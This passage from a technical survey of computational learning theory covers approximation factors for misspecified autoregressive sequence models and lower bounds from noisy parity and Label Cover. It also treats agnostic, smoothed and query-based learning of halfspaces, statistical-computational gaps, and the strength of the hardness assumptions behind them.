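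For a finite sample, the factor also contains 1/δ. Suppose the rare context in the first example occurs once in 7,000 cases and the learner has 700 sequences. About one such sample in ten contains the rare context, and a single appearance makes training select B, whose squared distance is now more than 700 times A's. Rohatgi and colleagues remove the dependence on 1/δ by training on several separate parts of the data and then using fresh sequences to select among the resulting models.

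### Measuring error by KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the approximation factor grows with H because error is measured in Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between complete sequences, which is the model's expected log-loss minus the target's. Log-loss training minimises this quantity, so the approximation factor can be made as close to 1 as desired. The statistical term still grows with the length H, and is of order H·log|Π|/n when probability ratios are bounded. They prove that this growth is unavoidable, but more data can compensate for it.

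In the first example, B has the smaller KL divergence, so training selects the better model by that measure. KL divergence suits text compression, because a sequence with a tiny probability takes many bits to encode. For generating text, A is better, because its output is wrong in one context in a thousand, while B's is wrong in about one in five. An approximation factor near 1 is also a weak guarantee if the best model has a large KL divergence. In the one-parameter example, the smallest KL divergence stays above 0.31 for every H, while the smallest squared Hellinger distance shrinks like 1/H.

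### The ρ-estimator

Without a time limit, a constant C is possible. The method is the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed for general estimation problems and Rohatgi and colleagues applied to sequence models. It replaces the logarithm of a likelihood ratio with a bounded comparison. If a candidate gives a sequence probability p and a rival gives it probability q, the sequence contributes

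(√q − √p) / (√q + √p)

to the case against the candidate. This number always lies between −1 and 1, so no sequence can outweigh many others.

In the first example, let A be the candidate and B the rival. In the common context, p = 1 and q = 0.8, which contributes −0.056. In the rare context, p is nearly 0 and q = 1, which contributes almost exactly 1. The average is 0.999 × (−0.056) + 0.001 × 1 ≈ −0.055, which is negative, so the comparison favours A.

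The estimator compares each model with every other model and chooses the one with the best worst-case comparison. Its squared distance is at most 68 times the smallest in the class, plus a term of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. The search is trivial for ten models, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it to select among models trained on separate parts of the data.

For a class with many continuous parameters, the learner must solve a min-max problem over two sets of parameters. Each comparison contains a product of H probability ratios. The problem is not convex even for simple model classes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving it.

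### Fitting the steps one after another

Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss for each token does not close the gap for a broad family of methods, which they call iterative learners. An iterative learner chooses the model's steps in order. When it chooses step h, it has exact access to the target's first h steps and to its own earlier choices, but not to the target's later steps. If every position has its own parameters, the family includes every method that minimises a sum of separate losses for the steps. For some class, every iterative learner has an expected squared distance at least H/8 times the smallest possible.

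In the construction, the contexts are all H-bit strings, and the target always outputs the same hidden string z. To choose step h of the model, the learner must name a complete string. The model then outputs the h-th bit of that string, unless the context equals the string, when it outputs an error symbol. If the first h bits of the named string don't match z, the model never outputs z. Each distinct string the learner names adds one context in which the model fails.

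The best model uses z at every step and fails in one context. An iterative learner must guess the remaining bits of z, and even if it keeps each guess for as long as possible, the next bit contradicts it half the time. For H = 20, it guesses about ten different strings, so its model fails in about ten of the roughly one million contexts.

The misspecification here is of order 2^(−H), so at H = 100 no realistic sample would contain a context in which either model fails. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee below order H, but it does not show that every step-by-step method performs badly when the best model has a noticeable error. The earlier examples do show this for log-loss training, since the best squared distance there is of order 1/H. Rohatgi and colleagues leave a stronger construction for other step-by-step losses as an open problem.

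### Spreading a noisy parity over many tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models to study arbitrary polynomial-time algorithms. In these models, a known function φ turns the context and the tokens so far into d numbers, and the next token's probability is proportional to exp(θ·φ). Many language models have a final step of this form, but they also learn φ. With φ fixed, the log-loss is convex in θ, so gradient methods can minimise it. In the well-specified case, minimising it gives a squared distance of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. In the misspecified case, it gives C of order H if the size of θ·φ and the number of possible tokens are bounded.

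Their lower bound assumes that telling noisy parities of n bits from coin tosses takes more than 2^(n^β) time for every β < 1. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee

C ≤ e^((log max(d, H))^(1−c))

for any constant c > 0, however large a polynomial number of sequences it sees. These functions grow faster than every power of log H but more slowly than every power of H. The learner may be improper, since all it has to provide is a fast way to sample from its model.

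The proof turns noisy parity examples into sequences.

1. Take a noisy parity example, with n random signs x and a label that equals their hidden parity with probability 3/4.
2. Use x as the context and produce H tokens, each of which independently equals the parity with probability 1/2 + η, where η is slightly below 1/√H.
3. Run the learner on many such sequences.
4. For a fresh x, sample repeatedly from the learned model, take the majority of all the tokens as the predicted parity, and compare it with the noisy label of x.

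A whole sequence gives much more information about the parity than a single token, which gives almost none. With H = 10,000 and η = 0.005, one token equals the parity 50.5% of the time, while the majority of a sequence equals it about 84% of the time. Step 4 is the same hold-out test as before. The prediction agrees with the label at least 5/8 of the time if the learned model is close to the target, but only half the time if the labels are coin tosses.

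Step 2 requires some care because the reduction does not know the parity. Copying the label H times would make all the tokens wrong together in a quarter of the sequences. Instead the reduction first chooses how many tokens are +1. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of this number when the parity is +1 and −1. If the label is +1, the reduction draws from 1.5p₊ − 0.5p₋, and otherwise from 1.5p₋ − 0.5p₊. When the parity is +1, the label is right three quarters of the time, and the overall distribution is

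0.75·(1.5p₊ − 0.5p₋) + 0.25·(1.5p₋ − 0.5p₊) = p₊.

It then places the +1s at random positions. Both formulas give valid probabilities as long as neither p₊ nor p₋ exceeds three times the other. Because η is so small, this condition fails only for extreme counts, which the reduction cuts off with negligible effect.

The class must also contain a good model. The features are all the products of at most t of the signs in x, each multiplied by the token. As in Daniely's proof for halfspaces, a polynomial of degree t can match the parity whenever the sum of the signs lies between −t and t. For n = 100 and t = 40, the sum falls outside this range with probability below 0.0007, so the best model's squared distance is at most about 0.0013.

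This proof adapts a 2022 result by Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren on a single neuron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed nonlinear function. Their problem corresponds to H = 1, so all of the signal must come from one token, and the polynomial's huge coefficients make θ·φ very large. Their result shows that the approximation factor must grow with the permitted size of θ·φ, but it does not address sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues multiply the polynomial by roughly η, which keeps the inner products below 1, and use a longer sequence to make up for the weaker signal in each token.

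The proof uses an enormous H because η must be smaller than the inverse of the polynomial's coefficients. It sets H = n^(3t), which is 10^240 for n = 100 and t = 40. The theorem describes how the factor must grow and does not apply directly to texts of a particular length.

If we assume only that learning noisy parities takes more than 2^(n^β) time for some fixed β above 1/2, the bound is weaker and excludes factors of e^((log max(d, H))^c) for some small constant c. Known reductions do not support even this weaker assumption. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), existing reductions from worst-case problems do not establish hardness at constant noise beyond about 2^(√n) time.

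### Learning in blocks

Rohatgi and colleagues also show how to lower C by using more computation when there are only two possible tokens. Their algorithm divides the sequence into blocks of K tokens and learns the distribution of each block given the tokens before it. If the learner achieves a constant factor within each block, the errors of the H/K blocks add up to an overall factor of order H/K.

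Within a block, the algorithm uses a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator. It replaces the linear models with a larger class of functions, which makes the search over candidates and rivals a convex problem but also makes the output improper. The running time is exponential in the block length K but not in H, so it is polynomial when K is constant. Blocks of ten tokens reduce the factor about tenfold, but it still grows in proportion to H.

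For larger blocks, the running time is about 2^(K²). With K = H^(1/3), the factor is of order H^(2/3) and the running time is about 2^(H^(2/3)), which is less than exponential in H. These running times assume that θ and φ have bounded norm. The hard instances for the lower bound allow norms up to √d, for which the method's running time is exponential in d.

### A polynomial-time learner with factor √H

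The 2025 results left open whether a polynomial-time learner could achieve C = H^c for some c < 1. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that one can, with c = 1/2, when there are two possible tokens. Their learner is proper and attains a factor of order min(d, √H), even when θ and φ have lengths up to √d. Rohatgi and colleagues had seen little hope of efficient methods that improve substantially on order H, but this learner does so for this class.

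Sequences that even the best model fits poorly make learning difficult. Each sequence contributes a sum of H terms to the gradient of the log-loss, so a few poorly fitted sequences can push the parameter away from its best value. Let α be the total amount by which the target's probabilities exceed twice those of the best model. When d is larger than √H, the learner combines two gradients.

- The first uses a weight between 0 and 1 for each sequence. The learner chooses the weights so that the weighted gradients are not too large on average in any direction, under a rule that makes it cheap to suppress a few sequences and costly to suppress many.
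- The second is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a small number τ. It restores curvature that the weighting removes and that the search needs to find the best parameter.

The unexplained sequences then cause an error of order α/τ through the first gradient and τHα through the second. Setting τ = 1/√H makes both equal to √H·α. For H = 10,000, each is 100α, whereas τ = 0.1 would raise the second to 1,000α and τ = 0.001 would raise the first to 1,000α. If the target's probabilities never exceed twice those of the best model, α is zero and the approximation factor is constant.

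When d is at most √H, the learner instead fits models by maximum likelihood to many subsets of the data. At least one subset probably contains no unexplained sequences. The learner then uses bounded comparisons, like those of the ρ-estimator, to select a good model from those it fitted.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that √H is the best possible factor for proper learners if the dimension can be arbitrarily large. They assume only that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which is a much weaker assumption than the one about noisy parities.

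The proof uses Label Cover, the problem of labelling the nodes of a graph so that the labels at the two ends of each edge match under a given rule. The parameter θ encodes a labelling, and each context picks a random edge. The target tilts every token by order 1/m, and a linear model can reproduce this tilt only if the edge's labels match. If some labelling satisfies every edge, the best squared distance is at most 2/m. If no labelling satisfies more than a small share of the edges, every model gets the tilt wrong by order 1/m in a constant share of the contexts. Over H tokens, with H of order m², this error shifts the expected number of 1s by about one standard deviation, so the squared distance is at least a constant. A proper learner with an approximation factor well below m, or equivalently √H, could therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard.

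This argument does not apply to an improper learner, which can use a model outside the class to read the direction of the tilt from the context. As with 3-term DNF formulas, the hardness comes from the required form of the output.

### What remains open

For improper learners and binary tokens, the known results leave a wide range. The table ignores constants.

| Factor | H = 100 | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 | What is known |
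|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Log-loss training attains it |
| H^(2/3) | 22 | 464 | 10,000 | Block learning attains it in sub-exponential time, for bounded θ and φ |
| √H | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | A polynomial-time proper learner attains it |
| e^(√(ln H)) | 9 | 21 | 41 | No polynomial-time learner attains it, if noisy parities are hard |

A polynomial-time algorithm might achieve any factor between those in the last two rows, such as H^(1/4). Block learning does not help, because it beats √H only when K exceeds √H, and its running time is then about 2^H or more.

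The role of the dimension d is also unclear. The lower bound of Jiang and colleagues fixes H and lets d grow, so it does not exclude a constant factor when d is much smaller than √H. Both their learner and block learning require binary tokens. For larger vocabularies, the polynomial-time guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues is still of order H times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Rohatgi and colleagues question whether guarantees of this form suit language models. Since the squared distance never exceeds 2, a guarantee with a factor of 100 is informative only if the best model's squared distance is below 0.02. A model of long documents can easily exceed that, because small errors at many tokens add up.

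When a small model learns from a large one, the teacher's probability for each token is often available, and this extra information might remove the barrier. The parity reduction cannot supply these probabilities, so the lower bound does not apply. A simple way to use them is to mix a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's at every token during training. This removes the need for the bound W, but C remains of order H, up to logarithmic factors.

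Mixing at the level of whole sequences works better. The learner chooses the student π that maximises the sum of log(π(s) + π*(s)) over the training sequences s, where π* is the teacher. No sequence can then add more than ln 2 to the loss, relative to a student that matches the teacher exactly. In the first example, A's expected loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0007 and B's from 0.22 to 0.11, so training now chooses A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method attains a constant C, but they know of no efficient way to find the maximiser, even for autoregressive linear models.

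## What the lower bounds rule out and what they leave open

The lower bounds for tensors and halfspaces, like the one for sequence models, hold only under particular conditions. A typical one has this form:

If some noisy-equation problem is hard, no single polynomial-time algorithm that draws a stated number of examples can guarantee, for every distribution of examples, a risk within ε of the lowest risk in the class.

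Each condition in this sentence narrows what the bound rules out, and relaxing some of them makes efficient algorithms possible. Below, d is the input dimension and opt is the error of the best rule in the class.

### One algorithm with limited time and data

Any individual distribution is easy to learn. If the hidden signs in a tensor problem are a, an algorithm can output a suitably shrunken copy of a ⊗ a ⊗ a without using the data. This algorithm is fast, and no rank-one tensor does better for that distribution, but it fails for nearly all other sign patterns. A lower bound therefore always concerns a large family of distributions. It does not cover a learner with prior information about the hidden rule, such as the friendship network that Li and Ng use to complete a table of ratings.

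A lower bound on running time has to be read together with the number of examples. The tensor bound covers only sample sizes just below d^(3/2), unless a stronger assumption is made. In other problems, the method that needs the fewest examples is not the fastest. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) studies labels that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions, when the input distribution is rotationally symmetric. An algorithm that uses features of degree ℓ needs about d^(ℓ/2)/s examples and d^ℓ/s statistical queries to begin recovering these directions, where s is at most about 1 and measures how much information the features carry.

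Suppose s is d^(−0.8) for degree 1 and 1 for degree 2. Degree 1 then takes about d^1.3 examples and d^1.8 queries, while degree 2 takes about d examples and d² queries. The lower bounds of Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz suggest that no algorithm can use as few examples as degree 2 and as few queries as degree 1.

### A constant multiple of the best error

An algorithm with approximation factor C guarantees an error of at most C·opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace. For C = 3, this is about 3% when opt is 1%, but about 60% when opt is 20%, which is worse than guessing. In the hard instances for uniform bits and Gaussian inputs, opt is nearly 50%, so every hypothesis satisfies the guarantee for C = 3. The lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) therefore does not rule out constant-factor approximation. For arbitrary inputs, Daniely's theorem excludes every constant factor, so the positive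 results all assume something about the input distribution.

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex loss achieves error O(opt) + ε in polynomial time for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The inputs may have any log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave, as for a Gaussian. Minimising a convex loss instead can give an error larger than any constant multiple of opt, even for Gaussian inputs. A convex loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so a few mislabelled points far from the learned boundary can move it a long way.

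Daniely showed in 2015 that, for Gaussian inputs, the factor multiplying opt can be 1 + μ for any fixed μ > 0. With opt = 10% and μ = 0.1, the error is about 11%. This is consistent with the lower bound because, when opt is close to 1/2, achieving excess error ε requires μ of about 2ε, and the running time grows rapidly as μ shrinks.

Similar guarantees exist for single neurons, which output g(w·x) for a weight vector w and an activation function g. In *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, that w has length at most W, and that g is increasing with slope at most L. The learner knows neither w nor g. It uses a number of examples equal to d² times a polynomial in 1/ε, W and L, and finds a neuron whose square loss is at most C times the best possible plus ε, where the constant C does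 not depend on d, ε, W or L. Earlier hardness results rule out C = 1.

Their algorithm starts with a guess w and splits each input into its part along w and the part perpendicular to it. It then uses the average of the label times the perpendicular part at each fixed value of w·x. With clean labels, these averages are zero when w has the right direction, because the two parts of a Gaussian input are independent. Otherwise, they all point along the component of the true direction that w is missing. The leading eigenvector of a matrix built from these averages estimates that component, and the algorithm turns w towards it. Corrupted labels change the averages only to a limited extent, so the search stalls only when the loss is already within a constant factor of the best.

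The result also covers discontinuous activations, including halfspaces with any threshold. For general halfspaces, no efficient constant-factor algorithm is known for broad families of input distributions beyond the Gaussian.

Uniformly random bits cause a different difficulty, because many algorithms for continuous inputs rely on thin bands around the boundary containing few points. Under a Gaussian distribution, a band of width 0.01 around any boundary contains at most 0.4% of the inputs. With random bits, half of all inputs satisfy x1 + x2 = 0, so they lie exactly on the boundary of the halfspace x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

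In November 2025 Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first algorithm for uniform bits that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Its error is of order opt^(1/25) + ε. An algorithm from 2008 had a guarantee of the same form but took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. Even ignoring the constant factor, the new bound is below 1/2 only if opt is below 3 × 10⁻⁸, and below 10% only if opt is below 10⁻²⁵. The exponent may be improvable.

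The proof uses the fact that every halfspace over bits is close to one that either depends on only a few bits or has a few large weights and many small ones of similar size. In the second case, the sum of the small terms behaves like Gaussian noise. Given the few important bits, the label is +1 with a probability that rises smoothly with their weighted sum, so a convex program can estimate these bits' weights. The program needs so few examples that they probably include no wrong labels. For example, if the best halfspace is wrong on one example in a million, a sample of 1,000 has no wrong labels with probability 99.9%. The algorithm then fits the small weights with a second convex loss.

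### A best rule that must tolerate perturbations

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, leave the labels arbitrary and weaken the competitor instead. In their model, called smoothed agnostic learning, the learner's error must be at most opt_σ + ε, where

opt_σ = min over f in H of Pr[ f(x + σz) ≠ y ]

and z is a standard Gaussian vector. The learner trains on the original examples and predicts on the original distribution. Only the rules it competes with face perturbed inputs. At σ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning.

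Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with positive examples at 0.01 and negative ones at −0.01. A threshold at 0 makes no errors, but with σ = 0.1 the perturbation pushes a point across it 46% of the time, so opt_σ is 0.46. If the points lie at 0.3 and −0.3, opt_σ is only about 0.001. The learner therefore need not match a rule whose success depends on very fine distinctions. A perturbation of fixed size has little effect on huge vectors, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian inputs, which means that large values are as rare in every direction as under a Gaussian.

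The algorithm is again L1 polynomial regression. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and for a general input distribution there may be no low-degree polynomial that approximates the jump well. Averaging over the perturbation makes the halfspace rise gradually over a distance of about σ, so a low-degree polynomial can approximate it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a running time of d^poly(1/(σε)) for halfspaces, including for some discrete distributions used in hardness proofs. They also treat rules that depend on k directions, if the boundary's surface area is not too large.

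In December 2025 *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* removed the condition on surface area and reduced the exponent for halfspaces to about log(1/ε)/σ². It also extended the method to inputs with heavier, exponential tails, but the exponent there is itself exponential in log(1/ε)/σ. In February 2026 *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* showed that the sub-Gaussian bound is close to the best that statistical-query algorithms can achieve. Even for Gaussian inputs, these algorithms need an exponent of order at least 1/(σ + ε)² + log(1/ε).

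The table compares these exponents of d at σ = 0.1, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Excess error ε | Ordinary benchmark, Gaussian inputs | Smoothed, known algorithm | Smoothed, statistical-query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 461 | 87 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 691 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 921 | 109 |

An exponent of 461 is still useless in practice. But as ε shrinks, the exponent now grows like a logarithm instead of like 1/ε².

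The term 1/σ² is roughly the largest number of signs a parity can have and still survive perturbations of size σ. A parity of k signs corresponds to alternating strips of labels about 1/√k wide. The perturbations blur strips much narrower than σ, so those strips no longer give a halfspace any advantage. Strips wider than σ remain, and their parities have at most about 1/σ² signs.

For Gaussian inputs, the weaker benchmark opt_σ is close to opt. A perturbation with σ = 0.1 changes the output of any halfspace at most about 3% of the time, so opt_σ is at most opt + 0.03. Taking σ of order ε therefore gives an ordinary agnostic guarantee, with an exponent of about log(1/ε)/ε². For other distributions, opt_σ can be far larger than opt, as in the example with points at 0.01 and −0.01.

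Smoothed learning also covers learning with a margin, where a rule counts as wrong on a point if some shift of length γ would make it wrong. For halfspaces, any smoothed learner with σ of order γ/√(log(1/ε)) also meets the margin guarantee. When the inputs lie in the unit ball, the number of examples needed does not depend on d, and the running time is polynomial for fixed γ and ε. Daniely's hard instances also have a margin, but if his assumption is correct, that margin must shrink relative to the length of the input vectors as the dimension grows.

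Gaussian perturbations do not make sense for bits, so Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, flip each bit with probability σ instead. They prove a bound of the form d^poly(1/(σε)) for sub-Gaussian distributions on bit strings. Earlier algorithms for bits required strong structural assumptions, such as independent coordinates.

### Choosing which inputs to label

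The lower bounds for Gaussian inputs do not cover learners that can choose an input and see its label, which is called a membership query. Such access is realistic when labels come from an experiment or a deployed model that anyone can call, but usually not when they come from old records.

*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that uses queries to learn halfspaces under Gaussian inputs in time poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε), compared with d^poly(1/ε) for random examples. The labels can still be arbitrary.

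1. At many random points x, query the labels of nearby points and estimate how the local average label changes in each direction. This gradient exists even if the labels themselves jump.
2. Combine the gradients in a matrix and keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Their number depends on ε but not on d.
3. Draw random examples and run L1 regression using only these directions.

The proper learner from May 2026 finds its directions by fitting a polynomial in all d coordinates, a slow step that queries make unnecessary. The query algorithm runs in polynomial time if ε shrinks like a small power of 1/log d. With random examples, the lower bounds rule out polynomial time for any ε that tends to zero.

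The factor 2^poly(1/ε) may be unavoidable for proper query learners, which must output a halfspace. A proper query learner with running time polynomial in d/ε would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, which conjectures that it is hard to find small groups of nodes with relatively few edges to the rest of a graph. It is an open question whether improper query learners, which can output other kinds of hypotheses, also need this factor.

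Queries do not help when the input distribution is arbitrary. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, by a 2008 result of Feldman, weak agnostic learning of halfspaces remains hard even with queries. If the distribution never produces an input, that input's label does not affect any hypothesis's error and may be pure noise, so querying it need not reveal anything about the rule behind the labels that do affect error.

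### Random and bounded label noise

Two models milder than the agnostic one assume that a halfspace labels every input correctly before noise is added. Under random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η below 1/2. Under bounded (Massart) noise, the flip probability can vary by input but never exceeds η. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) argues that the bounded model is more realistic because real errors are rarely uniform. Ambiguous cases, for instance, are mislabelled more often than clear ones.

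Halfspaces remain learnable in polynomial time under random noise, but efficient algorithms appear to need more examples than algorithms with no time limit. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) study inputs of length 1 that lie at distance at least γ from the boundary. Without a time limit, about 1/(γ²ε) examples suffice for excess error ε at a fixed noise rate. Their polynomial-time algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²). They also prove that efficient statistical-query algorithms need about 1/(√γ·ε²) when the noise rate is 1/3. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, these formulas give 100,000 examples without a time limit, 100 million for their algorithm and about 3 million for the lower bound.

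In the hard instances, the hidden halfspace is +1 on only a fraction ε of the inputs. A learner with unlimited time can test a candidate halfspace using just the examples that the candidate classifies as +1. A constant multiple of 1/ε examples will include enough of these to show whether most of their labels agree with the candidate. A statistical-query algorithm cannot identify the relevant examples, so it has to average over the whole sample. The hidden halfspace changes that average by only about ε, while chance fluctuations are of order 1/√n for n examples, so the effect is larger than the fluctuations only when n exceeds about 1/ε².

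Under bounded noise, the usual polynomial-time guarantee is an error of η + ε rather than opt + ε. If labels flip with probability 30% on half the inputs and never on the other half, the best halfspace has an error of 15%, but the guaranteed error is about 30%. According to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025), the first polynomial-time algorithm to reach η + ε dates from 2019. A later algorithm needs about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples. Without a time limit, learning with bounded noise requires hardly more data than learning without noise, as long as η stays clearly below 1/2.

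For log-concave inputs, including Gaussian ones, an algorithm reaches opt + ε under bounded noise in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. With the same inputs and arbitrary labels, the known lower bounds on running time have 1/ε² in the exponent, so the hardness here comes from the freedom to choose labels.

### Gaps without misspecification

Halfspaces with random noise are well-specified, so their sample gap arises without misspecification. The gap is wider for sparse linear regression. Buhai and colleagues assume that the labels are y = a·x* + w, where the coefficient vector x* has only k nonzero entries and w is independent Gaussian noise. The inputs a are Gaussian, and their coordinates may be correlated in a way unknown to the learner. The learner must predict the noiseless values a·x* on the sample with mean squared error 0.01.

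Exhaustive search needs only about k·log(d/k) examples but takes time d^Ω(k). The lower bound for efficient learners is about k² examples and applies when k² is below d. For k = 100 and d = 1,000,000, exhaustive search needs about 900 examples and the lower bound for efficient learners is about 10,000, while known efficient methods that assume no extra conditions need about a million.

The proof starts from the problem of distinguishing two cases for Gaussian vectors in d + 1 dimensions. In the first, all coordinates are independent with variance 1. In the second, the variance is below 1 along one hidden sparse direction. Buhai and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases with far fewer than k² vectors. In a simplified version with k = 9, the vectors do not vary at all along the hidden direction, which has ten nonzero entries of equal size, one of them in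 the first coordinate.

1. Use the first coordinate of each vector as the label and the others as the input.
2. Run the regression algorithm and compute the mean square of its predictions.
3. Output "independent" if the result is near 0, and "hidden direction" otherwise.

If the coordinates are independent, the label is independent of the inputs. The correct coefficients are then all zero, so the mean square of the predictions is at most 0.01. In the other case, the lack of variation makes the label exactly a signed sum of nine of the inputs, with variance 0.9. Predictions with mean squared error 0.01 then have a root mean square of at least √0.9 − 0.1, or about 0.85, so their mean square is at least 0.72. The test uses only the predictions, so it works even if the algorithm returns a vector with no zeros, and the lower bound therefore covers improper learners.

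In this simplified version, the noise level differs between the two cases, so the regression algorithm must work without being given the noise level. The full proof removes this requirement, but it cannot give a bound above k² because the LASSO, a standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, solves these instances with about k²·log d examples. Proving that efficient methods need close to d examples would require a different construction.

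The problems that Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz study are also well-specified. Let z1, z2 and z3 be the signs of a Gaussian input along three hidden perpendicular directions. With unlimited time, about d examples suffice to find the directions. If the label is z1·z2·z3, efficient statistical-query and low-degree methods need about d^(3/2) examples, the same power as in 3-XOR. (A low-degree method computes a polynomial of low degree in the data.) Adding a term can make the problem easier. If the label is z1 + z1·z2·z3, a learner can find z1 from the linear term. Multiplying the label by z1 then gives 1 + z2·z3, which involves only two unknown directions. The whole procedure needs only about d examples.

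Learning parity with noise shows that a gap can exist without misspecification, and that a problem can even be hard without it no matter how many samples are available. For halfspaces, however, misspecification turns an easy problem into a hard one, so one has to determine its effect separately for each class.

### Typical data and particular data sets

A lower bound over all distributions leaves open whether typical data are hard. In the sparse regression proof, the coefficient vector depends on the inputs: it follows exactly the direction in which they vary too little. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) shows that if the positions of the nonzero coefficients are instead chosen at random, independently of the inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm needs only a number of examples polynomial in k, log d and 1/ε, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. The exponential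 gap that many researchers believed in then disappears, so any hard instance must match the coefficients to the inputs.

The algorithm can fail on a fraction δ of the possible sets of k positions, and its running time is polynomial in 1/δ. There are fewer than d^k such sets, so setting δ below 1/d^k would make it succeed on all of them. The running time would then be a power of d^k, which is no better than brute force.

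The lower bounds also apply to random instances, not only to a few contrived inputs. In the tensor problem, the observed positions are uniformly random, and the hidden signs may be random too. If the 3-XOR conjecture holds, no efficient learner can succeed reliably on such instances, so an algorithm cannot be repaired by adding a rule for a short list of exceptions. In the lower bounds for halfspaces, the inputs are Gaussian, and a random hidden direction is as hard as any other. Only the way the labels depend on the inputs is special. A lower bound's relevance to an application therefore depends on whether the application's labels could contain a faint parity or a pattern of narrow strips, which average-case hardness for random equations does not establish.

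An asymptotic bound also gives no threshold for a particular data set, because a superpolynomial function can be smaller than a polynomial at realistic sizes. At d = 10,000, the superpolynomial 2^(d^0.1) is about 6, while the polynomial d^100 is 10^400. In Daniely's proof, ruling out learners that use about N^2.7 examples in N dimensions requires equations with K = 10,000 unknowns each. If there are n unknowns in total, N is about n^921, so the theorem implies nothing about halfspaces in a thousand dimensions.

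The same applies to tensor completion. We cannot use the 3-XOR conjecture or the theorem to predict whether a given program will complete a single table with d = 10,000 and 500,000 observed entries, which is half of d^(3/2).

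## How firm the hardness assumptions are

Apart from results for restricted kinds of algorithm and for artificial classes, the lower bounds for improper learners rest on an unproven assumption, usually that some problem about random noisy equations is hard. P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption that researchers have tested far more, but it concerns worst cases. It implies that every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be extremely rare, and random equations might still be easy.

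### The barrier to using P ≠ NP

In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that standard kinds of proof are unlikely to derive the hardness of improper learning from the assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Blanc and colleagues explain that if such a proof translates each formula into one learning problem, or into several problems fixed in advance, then the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Most researchers believe that all its levels are different.

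As a simple case, suppose a reduction turns each formula F into a fast program that converts random bits into labelled examples (x, y). If F is satisfiable, some rule in the class produces all the labels. If F is unsatisfiable, the labels are fair coin tosses, so no learner can predict them. Every unsatisfiable formula then has a short proof of unsatisfiability, consisting of two input strings on which the program outputs the same x with opposite labels. No such pair exists for a satisfiable formula, because a rule gives each x only one label. These short proofs would imply NP = coNP, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its first level.

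To avoid this, the labels for unsatisfiable formulas would have to be unpredictable to fast algorithms without being truly random. Nobody knows how to construct such labels assuming only P ≠ NP.

### A sample gap from NP-hardness

Blanc and colleagues avoid the barrier by considering only learners that use few examples. Their class has VC dimension 1, and each informative example contains a formula with n variables and one bit of its encoded solution. A learner with O(n) examples needs only linear time, but no polynomial-time learner succeeds with O(log n) examples unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

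The proof turns a learner that uses s examples into an algorithm for satisfiability.

1. Given a formula F, choose s random positions in the encoded solution. The correct labels are unknown, so go through all 2^s possible lists of labels.
2. Run the learner on each list and record the bits it predicts for all positions.
3. Use the error-correcting code to turn these bits into an assignment, and check whether it satisfies F.

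If F is satisfiable, one of the lists is correct. On that list the learner predicts most of the encoded solution, and the code repairs the remaining errors. For s = 20 this takes about a million runs of the learner. In general, s = c·log n requires n^c runs, which is polynomial. But s = n requires 2^n runs, so the argument does not apply to learners with that many examples, and they can in fact learn the class easily.

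Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every NP problem, then practically every class that researchers study would be efficiently learnable with a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues use the same proof to show the converse, so the two conditions are equivalent. Their lower bound holds even for uniformly distributed inputs if the class is modified.

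But the class is artificial, and no similar proof is known for low-rank tensors or halfspaces. For those classes, the assumptions about random equations have to be judged on other evidence.

### Statistical-query algorithms

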